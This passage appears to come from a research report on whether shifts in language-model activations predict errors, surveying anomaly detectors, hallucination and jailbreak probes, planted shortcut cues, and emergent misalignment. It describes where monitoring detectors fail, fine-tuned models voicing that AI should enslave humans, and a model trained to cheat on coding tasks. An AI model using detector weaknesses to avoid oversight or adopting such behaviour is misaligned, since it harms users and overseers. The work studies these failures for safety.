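Someone running a small model could compare its activations on each new prompt with those on familiar prompts, and check the answer by hand if the difference was large. This would be useful whatever causes the shift, but only if large differences tend to come with wrong answers.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Detecting an unusual input is different from predicting that the model will get it wrong. In the earlier two-by-two table of word-definition prompts, a novelty detector separates clean prompts from altered ones (the rows), while an error predictor has to separate right answers from wrong ones (the columns).

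Suppose Gemma 2 2B answers 1,000 clean definitions correctly and then sees each of them again with one typo. At the 0.86 accuracy that Tsuji and colleagues measured, it would get 860 right and 140 wrong. A perfect typo detector would flag all 1,000 misspelt definitions, so it would catch every failure, but 86% of its flags would be on definitions the model got right.

The same detector can look good in a study that mixes clean and misspelt definitions. Of the 1,860 right answers, 1,000 are unflagged and score lower than every failure, and the other 860 are flagged and tie with the failures. Counting ties as half, the detector's AUROC for predicting errors is (1,000 + 430)/1,860, or 0.77. On the misspelt definitions alone, the AUROC is 0.5, because the detector gives them all the same score. A fair test should compare right and wrong answers to altered prompts only.

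The example also leaves out mistakes on ordinary prompts, which a novelty detector would miss. And very different activations don't always lead to a different answer, as Kervadec and colleagues found when they compared human and machine-made prompts.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a detector that really does predict errors will raise many false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs cause a failure, and a detector catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 cause failures and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are right is

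$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{95}{590} \approx 16\%.$$

If 14% of inputs caused failures, as with the misspelt definitions, about 76% of the same detector's alarms would be right. If 1% did, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1% of the harmless inputs for even half of its alarms to be right.

An alarm that is right 16% of the time may be good enough if checking answers takes little effort. A person would read 590 answers instead of 10,000 and still find 95 of the 100 failures. But the alarm would be a poor basis for automatically refusing to answer. AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so a high AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false in practice.

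### Neuron coverage in software testing

Software engineers tried to connect unusual activations with failures before most of the work on language models. Programmers often measure how thorough a set of tests is by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. This doesn't help much with a neural network, because nearly any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead:

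$$\text{coverage}_t(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons that exceed } t \text{ on at least one input in } T}{\text{total number of neurons}},$$

where $T$ is the set of test inputs and $t$ is a threshold. The standard 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three digit classifiers. If faults can hide in neurons that no test has activated, then tests that activate more neurons should find more faults.

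*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) questioned this, arguing that high-coverage tests probably found faults because their designers were searching for adversarial examples, not because of the coverage itself.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on eight networks that classified images or steered a car. They modified two standard attack algorithms by adding a term that rewards activity spread over more neurons. They varied the strength of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of test images with different coverage. They counted a successful attack as a defect.

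Coverage had a strong positive correlation with defects in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. In 44 of the 64, higher coverage went with less natural images. Coverage may have correlated poorly with defects partly because an attack that must also raise coverage is less free to cause errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against any connection between unusual activations and failure. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider coverage useless. Still, activating a previously inactive neuron is clearly not a reliable sign of a fault.

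*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar result by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on test cases designed to increase coverage. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not improve accordingly.

### Coverage as a novelty detector

Coverage later proved more successful at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, measured how often each neuron's state had occurred in training, instead of counting which neurons a set of tests activates. They define a neuron's state $z_i$ by multiplying its output by a gradient that reflects its influence on the prediction, then squeezing the result into the range from 0 to 1. The coverage score of that state is

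$$\Phi_i(z_i) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(z_i),\, r)}{r},$$

where $\kappa_i(z_i)$ is the density of training inputs around that state and $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. If $r$ is 0.5, a state with a density of 0.1 scores 0.2, and any state with a density of 0.5 or more scores 1. A low average over all neurons suggests an unfamiliar input.

They tested this on a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 by giving it pictures from four other collections, including handwritten digits and textures. The average AUROC for telling these from CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.946, and it was 0.870 for a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Both averages were higher than those of the earlier methods they compared, but the results depended on the type of shift. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC for photographs of places was 0.731, while one older method scored 0.834.

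In these tests, the classifier must get the unusual inputs wrong, because it can only answer with a class such as "cat" or "truck" when shown, for example, a handwritten 7. A misspelt definition such as "a young s5wan" still has a right answer, which Gemma 2 2B usually gives. Good results on these pictures therefore don't show that coverage can predict a language model's errors.

Liu, Tian and colleagues also used coverage to compare whole models, and found that image models whose training data covered more of their neurons' range tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar data. This comparison could help a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show which of a model's answers are wrong.

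### Detecting an unusual way of answering

A detector could also look for signs that the model is reaching its answer in an unusual way, even when the input looks normal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced this problem as mechanistic anomaly detection. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested it on fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. The models had learned to answer as accurately as they could if a question mentioned one set of names ("Alice-like"), but to follow a rule that was only sometimes right if it mentioned another set ("Bob-like").

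The researchers gave each detector activations from easy questions with Alice-like names as examples of normal behaviour. They then tested it on harder questions with names that it had not seen. The best detector that judged each question separately used the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x)^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $x$ is a vector of activations from one layer, $\mu$ is the average vector on the normal examples and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions varied independently, this would be the sum of their squared standardised shifts. It is therefore close to the measures used to rank neurons, except that it combines all the dimensions into one number and, in this experiment, they came from the residual stream.

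The researchers compared activations with attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". The table gives the average AUROC over ten sets of questions for the best detector of each kind.

| Information available to the detector | Activations | Attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal examples only | 0.871 | 0.852 |
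| Normal examples and the unlabelled test questions | 0.936 | 0.840 |

Scores varied widely around the averages, depending on the set of questions. Detectors based on activations scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten sets, including arithmetic and questions about city populations. Attribution scores typically reached about 0.9 on such easy sets. But activations did poorly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and attribution did notably better.

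Neither worked reliably on film-review sentiment or school science. In the science set, the right answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones, so normal examples from one group were a poor guide to the other. Combining activations with attribution scores did not significantly improve detection.

These detectors seem to detect how the model reaches its answer rather than whether the answer is wrong. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.866 on questions where the rule gave the accurate answer and 0.856 where it did not. A detector of mistakes should have scored much lower on the first group. A warning that a model is using an unreliable rule could still be useful before the rule causes an error, but it should not count as a prediction that the current answer is wrong.

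In a smaller experiment, EleutherAI used the same methods to detect adversarial images. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance for a robust one. Attribution scores were slightly better than chance for the robust classifier.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Researchers can also train a detector directly on right and wrong answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this for hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all larger than the small models considered here, in four steps:

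1. Sample several answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and label the answers true or false.
2. For each neuron, measure its contribution at the tokens that contain the answer. This is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the whole feed-forward layer's output.
3. Train a sparse probe to separate true from false answers using these contributions.
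4. Keep the neurons to which the probe gives positive weights, which means that larger contributions point to a false answer. These are the H-Neurons.

The probes used very few neurons, about 35 of the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then tested the probes on other questions. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist asks about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. The table gives the probes' accuracy in two of the models, with probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

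| Questions | Gemma 3 4B: H-Neurons | Gemma 3 4B: random neurons | Llama 3.1 8B: H-Neurons | Llama 3.1 8B: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 59.7% | 63.3% | 53.0% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 52.9% |
| NonExist | 71.9% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

H-Neurons gave higher accuracy than random neurons in every comparison across the six models except the one for Llama 3.1 8B on invented entities. In Mistral 7B, H-Neurons gave 91.1% accuracy on invented entities, but random neurons gave 80.9%, so much of that accuracy did not depend on selecting particular neurons.

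In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They asked each question ten times and kept only those that the model always or never answered correctly, which probably made the two groups easier to separate. A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.811 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. A probe trained on BioASQ had an AUROC of 0.969 on BioASQ but only 0.626 on TriviaQA and 0.646 on NQ-Open.

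A probe with an AUROC above 0.5 on new questions may still need a new alarm threshold. When Cavus and colleagues applied the BioASQ probe to the other two sets, it still ranked false answers somewhat above true ones. But at its old threshold, its balanced accuracy, which gives true and false answers equal weight, was 0.50, no better than guessing. Choosing a new threshold would require labelled examples of the new questions.

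The selected neurons also changed when the search was repeated on resampled training data. The average overlap between lists was 0.45 to 0.69, where identical lists score 1. The probes trained on NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe scored 0.809 on BioASQ. Many neurons seem to carry similar information about whether an answer is false, so a probe can work without relying on a particular set of them.

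Setting nine H-Neurons to zero also failed to make Gemma 3 4B more truthful. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with a fall to 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers. Neurons that help to predict errors therefore do not necessarily cause them.

Probes transfer much less well between less similar tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained them on general knowledge, law, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and faults in code, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average AUROC was 0.783 on new questions from the same subject and 0.563 on questions from another subject.

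Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their tasks also differ in format. In some, the model has to state a fact, while in others it has to choose an option or classify a text. They also counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment. A probe might fail to transfer because it learned to recognise wrong answers in one format. Testing several subjects in the same format would help separate the two explanations.

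### Attacks that a probe has not seen

The type of attack can matter as much as the type of question. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used 35 attack methods to collect 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They trained probes on the residual stream at the last token to predict which attempts would succeed.

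The probes worked well on methods seen in training but often poorly on a method left out. Their average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many did worse than guessing. A probe for misspelt prompts might likewise learn the effects of inserted characters and fail on swapped letters or optimised prompts, so it would need testing on kinds of alteration it was not trained on.

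### Checking whether the usual mechanism still works

The strongest results under distribution shift come from a different approach. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for internal variables that cause a model's correct answers on familiar prompts. They then checked whether those variables still worked normally on unfamiliar ones. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five tasks:

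- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name the recipient, as in the earlier sentence about Ann and Tom.
- In PriceTag, it has to judge whether a price lies between two limits.
- RAVEL tests its recall of facts.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- UnlearnHP tests whether it follows an instruction.

The researchers changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the task, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or adding typos. They chose changes that lowered accuracy, but the model still answered between 55% and 96% of the altered prompts correctly, depending on the task and the change. A detector that flagged every altered prompt as a failure would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

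Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for IOI:

1. On familiar prompts, find the part of the residual stream that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers check the location by copying that part between prompts and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.
2. Run the unfamiliar prompt and record the same part. If the model answers "Ann", it should contain the value "first".
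3. Copy the recorded part into several familiar prompts that the model normally answers correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the first name in those prompts. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the answer to the unfamiliar prompt was right.

If the copied part doesn't have its usual effect, the model probably reached its answer another way, and that answer is less trustworthy. The method resembles activation patching, but the researchers use the result to predict errors on new prompts.

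They compared it with the model's confidence, measured as the probability the model gave its own answer, and with probes trained to recognise right answers from activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROC for six of the ten changes. Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, it shows the best one. Each test used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to altered prompts, so a method that only detected the alteration would score 0.5.

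| Change to the prompt | Task accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag: different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI: names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
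| UnlearnHP: longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. A probe's score on familiar prompts can be very misleading. On PriceTag, the last-token probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but 0.627 when the currency changed. On IOI, its score fell from 0.822 to 0.444 when the researchers reworded the sentences, which means the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

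Confidence can be measured without access to neurons, so an internal signal should at least outperform it to be worth using. Confidence beat counterfactual simulation on the longer UnlearnHP prompts and came close to it on MMLU. Huang and colleagues suggest that counterfactual simulation has a smaller advantage on MMLU because its questions have little in common except the multiple-choice format.

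The near-perfect IOI score calls for some caution. The researchers describe two ways to decide what the copied part should contain, from the unfamiliar prompt itself or from the model's answer to it. Working it out from the prompt means already knowing the right answer, which a user who needs an error detector usually doesn't. Using the model's answer avoids this problem but can miss errors, such as when the model wrongly computes "second" and then uses that value normally.

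Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Neurons that pass a patching test, and so have a causal effect on the answer, could also predict errors poorly. A neuron that recognises "swan" may be essential to the answer "cygnet" and still behave the same way when a later layer makes an error.

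Counterfactual simulation also requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task, and to run the model several times for each prompt they check. The variables are combinations of residual-stream dimensions, so the results don't show that individual neurons would work as well.

### Which internal signals have predicted errors

Probes trained on right and wrong answers have predicted errors on new questions similar to those they were trained on. They have had mixed success on different subjects, and little success when the task changed as well. Causal variables have predicted errors when the wording, language or format changed but the task stayed the same. Neither method uses how far a neuron's activation moves between two prompts. Methods that measure distance from normal activations have mostly detected unfamiliar pictures or an unusual way of answering.

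The size of a shift might still predict errors in a small model. Tsuji and colleagues' task would be a good way to test this. Researchers could rank the neurons of Gemma 2 2B using inserted characters, then use the top neurons' shifts to predict errors on definitions with swapped letters. Every test definition should contain a typo, and the shifts would have to predict errors better than the model's confidence does.

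## Activation shifts as a sign of misgeneralisation

Even a shift that reliably predicted wrong answers wouldn't show why the answers were wrong. If a typo garbles the input and Gemma 2 2B answers "duckling", the model may simply have broken down instead of following a wrong rule. To infer such a rule from a ranking of neurons, a researcher has to assume that:

1. the adversarial changes resemble changes that the model will meet in use;
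2. the neurons that shift carry the cue that the model wrongly relies on;
3. the same neurons drive the model's behaviour on natural OOD inputs;
4. the resulting behaviour competently follows a wrong rule and isn't just a breakdown.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

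### The word "film"

Suppose someone fine-tunes a small model to label reviews as positive or negative. In the training set, every positive review contains the word "film", and every negative one uses "movie" instead. The model is meant to judge the reviewer's opinion, but the rule "answer positive if the review contains 'film'" fits the training data just as well.

To keep the example simple, imagine that only two neurons matter. Neuron F has an activation of 4 if the review contains "film" and 0 otherwise. Neuron N responds to negative words, with an activation of 0 for "wonderful", 2 for "dull" and 6 for "dreadful". The model answers "positive" if the score

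$$y = uF - vN + b$$

is above zero, where training sets $u$, $v$ and $b$. A model that learned sentiment might have $u = 0$, $v = 1$ and $b = 1$. One that learned the word might have $u = 1$, $v = 0$ and $b = -2$, and one that learned both might have 0.5 for all three. The table gives their scores.

| Review | F | N | Learned sentiment | Learned the word | Learned both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
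| "a wonderful film" (as in training) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| "a dull movie" (as in training) | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| "a dull film" | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| "a dreadful film" | 4 | 6 | −5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| "a wonderful movie" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |

All three models label the training reviews correctly. The model that learned the word gets all the other reviews wrong, and the one that learned both gets only "a dull film" wrong.

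A researcher changes "a dull movie" to "a dull film" and ranks the neurons by activation shift. In all three models, neuron F rises by 4 and neuron N doesn't change, so the rankings are identical. F comes first even in the model that learned sentiment, where it has no effect on the answer. F shifts because the word changed, and would shift in any model that can recognise the word.

Shift times gradient does better because it lets the researcher rule out the harmless case. Neuron F now scores 0 in the model that learned sentiment, 4 in the one that learned the word and 2 in the one that learned both. But neuron N still scores 0 in all three because its activation didn't change, and F again ranks first whether the model learned only the word or both. The difference between 4 and 2 doesn't separate those two cases, since doubling $u$, $v$ and $b$ in the third model would raise F's score to 4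 without changing any labels.

To separate those two models, the researcher has to change the opinion and keep the word "film". Changing "a dull film" to "a dreadful film" switches the third model's answer to "negative" but doesn't affect the second model's answer. Even then, neuron F might respond to something broader than one word, such as formal writing. Testing casual reviews that say "film" and formal ones that don't would help to show which it responds to. Langosco and colleagues had the same trouble determining whether their CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for a wall.

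The choice of adversarial prompts also matters. A string of rare tokens might flip the answer without involving F, and the researcher would then miss the false cue.

A warning system based on unusual activations could miss it too. On "a dull film", both neurons have values that were common in training, and only the combination is new. Similarly, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that many OOD detectors fail on inputs with strong false cues, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer. So misgeneralisation may produce less unusual activity than a harmless typo does.

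### Whether adversarial changes resemble ordinary ones

The resemblance is plausible for word swaps and typos. Some people write "film" where others write "movie", and if a website's reviewers all wrote "film", the same swap would appear in thousands of reviews.

Optimised prompts are harder to justify, because nobody types them. The search that produces them may exaggerate cues that also occur in ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues' neuron for "for example" supports this, since the optimised prompts that activated it most were full of phrases about examples. But attacks often differ even from one another, and Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on jailbreak methods they hadn't seen in training. A cue that one kind of attack exposes may therefore have little to do with the failures that ordinary users will see.

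### Whether the shifting neurons carry the false cue

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran something close to the "film" example on GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 film reviews and planted actors' names as false cues. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but that was enough to change the model's accuracy on new reviews a great deal:

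| | Name tied to positive reviews | Original name | Name tied to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When 1% of the reviews contained names, the model misclassified every review in which the name and the opinion disagreed. Even when only 80% of the reviews with a given name had the matching label, accuracy on these conflicting reviews fell by 4 points.

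The researchers then used a form of activation patching to trace how the name affected the answer. They swapped the planted name for a random one of the same length and gender. This is a better control than deleting the name, because both versions contain one. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect, with head 11.2 the strongest. These heads got their information about the name mainly from feed-forward layers, especially the first. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied the activations along this route into runs with a random name, they reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

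This is good evidence that a false cue can be traced to a location in a small model. But the researchers patched whole feed-forward layers, so they don't show that a few neurons carry the cue. They also knew what the cue was before they looked for it. Someone who started from a ranking would see the word detectors that shift in every model, along with any neurons that shift because features interfere or the text is unfamiliar.

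One of the three heads was 10.10, which García-Carrasco and colleagues blamed for errors in acronyms. A component that carries a false cue in one task may be useful in another.

### Whether the same neurons matter on ordinary inputs

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well by remembering the answers, so its high score is weak evidence of how it will do on new questions. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) looks for the neurons responsible by comparing models trained on test questions with models that weren't. In Llama 2 7B, patching about 5,000 neurons, or 1.4% of the total, lowered the accuracy of models trained on test questions to roughly that of the other models, whose accuracy hardly changed when patched. Beyond 20,000 neurons, both got worse.

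One would hope to see that pattern if neurons supported a wrong rule and little else. Tsuji and colleagues' typo neurons didn't show it, because the models also needed them for definitions without typos.

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, went further and tried to improve models by removing neurons. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's most confident answer, then set the top-ranked neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 44.9% to 49.7% in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose by 7.6 points. Removing random neurons generally didn't help.

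Ali and colleagues think the removed neurons relied on correlations that held only in particular datasets. Their results fit that explanation, but they chose the layer and the number of neurons to remove based on what most improved accuracy on sample questions from the same task. This method could select any removal that helped, including one that only corrected a bias towards option A. To support their explanation, they would have to identify the correlation and show that the model's answers stop following it once the neurons are removed.

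### Whether the model follows a rule or breaks down

The actor names give unusually clear evidence on this point. The name tied to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 30 points but raised it on negative ones by 17. Damage alone should not make a model better at recognising negative reviews. The errors are all in the direction the planted rule predicts, and the model still partly uses opinion, as in the "learned both" column above.

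Disabling the heads that responded most to the names reduced the average accuracy loss on conflicting reviews from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than 1 point, so the heads did little for this task apart from carrying the cue.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent seems to have learned both goals, and the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

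Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced those channels' activations with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's preferred move where the two routes parted in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also partly redirect the agent, as if they had put cheese in a new spot, by changing one of 32,768 activations. Moving the cheese itself was more effective, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

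These channels represent the intended goal rather than the mistaken one, so a researcher who found only these might have concluded that the agent had learned the right goal. Mini and colleagues also found them by eye, in a maze where a person can tell what a representation of the cheese's location should look like. Most rules in a language model can't be pictured this way.

The case against calling a failure misgeneralisation is strongest when the wrong answers have no common direction. For many of the failures in earlier sections, either the wrong answers have no common direction or nobody has checked for one.

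### Emergent misalignment

All these comparisons change the input and keep the model fixed. Much of the recent evidence on how language models misgeneralise comes from between-model shifts, which are differences between a model before and after fine-tuning. Applying that evidence to adversarial prompts requires a further argument.

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model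 gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for example for teaching.

This resembles misgeneralisation, because a rule such as "answer as a malicious adviser would" fits the training data and also applies well beyond code. Betley and colleagues nevertheless distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. They describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which makes it hard to use as an example of a model competently pursuing the wrong goal.

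Some of it is also a loss of coherence. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code answered incoherently 33% of the time. The figure was under 1% for models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, so those models are more likely to have learned a rule. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment mostly in stronger models, but other researchers have since produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

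### Persona features

A popular explanation is that the model already contains representations of characters, or personas, and that narrow fine-tuning makes a bad one more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for them in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. Their method is close to the ranking procedure in this report, except that the model changes and the prompts don't:

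1. Record each feature's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and see whether it becomes misaligned. Subtract it in the fine-tuned model and see whether the misalignment goes away.
4. Read the texts that activate the features with the largest effects.

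The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

The team ranked the features by the size of their shift. The ten features with the strongest effects had ranks between 10 and 573, with an average of 229. The average would be about 500 if rank within the top 1,000 were unrelated to effect, so the ranking was somewhat informative. It was also very useful for discarding 99.95% of the features. But none of the nine features that shifted most was among the ten with the strongest effects, so a researcher who relied on the ranking without the test in step 3 would have picked the wrong ones.

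Later studies support the causal claim. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models. This induced misalignment in up to 62% of answers, and almost completely reversed it in models that were already misaligned. Soligo (2025) found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the directions that different bad datasets produce in a model.

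*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are residual-stream directions for character traits. These vectors form early in pre-training, and ones taken from those early stages still steer the finished chat model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. If ordinary models contain these directions, only a change in how active they are, not their presence, could indicate a problem.

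Even an increase in a feature's activation can be harmless. In a partial replication with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, many of the suspicious features also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice. They rose more after bad advice, so the size of the increase is still somewhat informative. But someone who looked only at the model trained on bad advice would overestimate how much of the increase was due to that advice.

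### From prompt to persona

Shifts between prompts and shifts between models may sometimes involve the same directions. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, so an adversarial prompt can activate the same feature that bad fine-tuning strengthens.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response tokens were identical, so the difference in activations over them had to come from the instruction. These differences pointed in similar directions across four subjects, and Nadaf used them to extract a small set of residual-stream directions before any harmful fine-tuning.

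He then removed those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Directions found by measuring the shift between two prompts therefore control how the model generalises from later training.

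This is the closest anyone has come to the argument of this section, but important gaps remain. The prompts were descriptions of a speaker, chosen because they concern recklessness, rather than attacks, and nobody had to work out the relevant rule from an unexplained ranking. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked that learning altogether rather than just its spread to other subjects. All the results come from one 14-billion-parameter model, and the units are directions rather than neurons.

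### How early the signals appear

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad data in fine-tuning. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. The score first rose above zero with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception in other tests.

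This is prediction across models with different amounts of bad data, not a forecast of what a single model will do later. The team had also chosen the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they acknowledge not knowing how well the causal test would work without a known bad behaviour to measure. They call their case relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was obvious and the fine-tuning was brief.

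An exploratory experiment found a similar gap in smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained each model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then compared its residual stream in layer 12 with that of a model trained only on good advice. Measured by cosine distance, the activations moved 28% as far with 5% bad advice as with 100%, and 45% as far with 10%. But AI judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to open-ended questions only at 100% bad advice. Questions optimised to bring out bad behaviour lowered that threshold to 50%.

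The activation shifts could have two simpler explanations than hidden misalignment that the judges miss. First, any two fine-tuning runs differ somewhat, so part of the 28% may have nothing to do with bad advice. Training a second model only on good advice, with a different random seed, would show how much. Second, cosine distance can register tiny changes, while a judge flags an answer only when it is bad enough. Suppose an answer's quality drops steadily from 90 to 20 as the share of bad advice rises from 0 to 100%, and the judge flags anything below 30. The judge would flag nothing until the share reached about 86%, even though the answers had been getting worse from the start.

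A fairer comparison would use an output measure that is just as sensitive. Nadaf used the difference in log-probability between misaligned and aligned answers to the same question. He found that the first step of fine-tuning predicted how this measure would change over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of questions. But the prediction wasn't specific to harmful training. It mostly captured how easily the answers to each question moved at all, and a first step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code did.

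An early signal helps someone decide whether to release a model only if it separates models that would go on to misbehave from those that wouldn't. If a feature rises at 5% bad data but the finished model doesn't misbehave on any of the 44 questions, the rise may be a false alarm, or the misbehaviour may be too rare for so few questions to reveal. We can't tell which from the present results.

### Traces of narrow training

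Between-model shifts can also show what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. Then they translated the average differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what text it produced. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investing" and "high", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance.

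An AI agent with access to this information about activations identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models, after asking at most five questions. An agent that could just chat with the models did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

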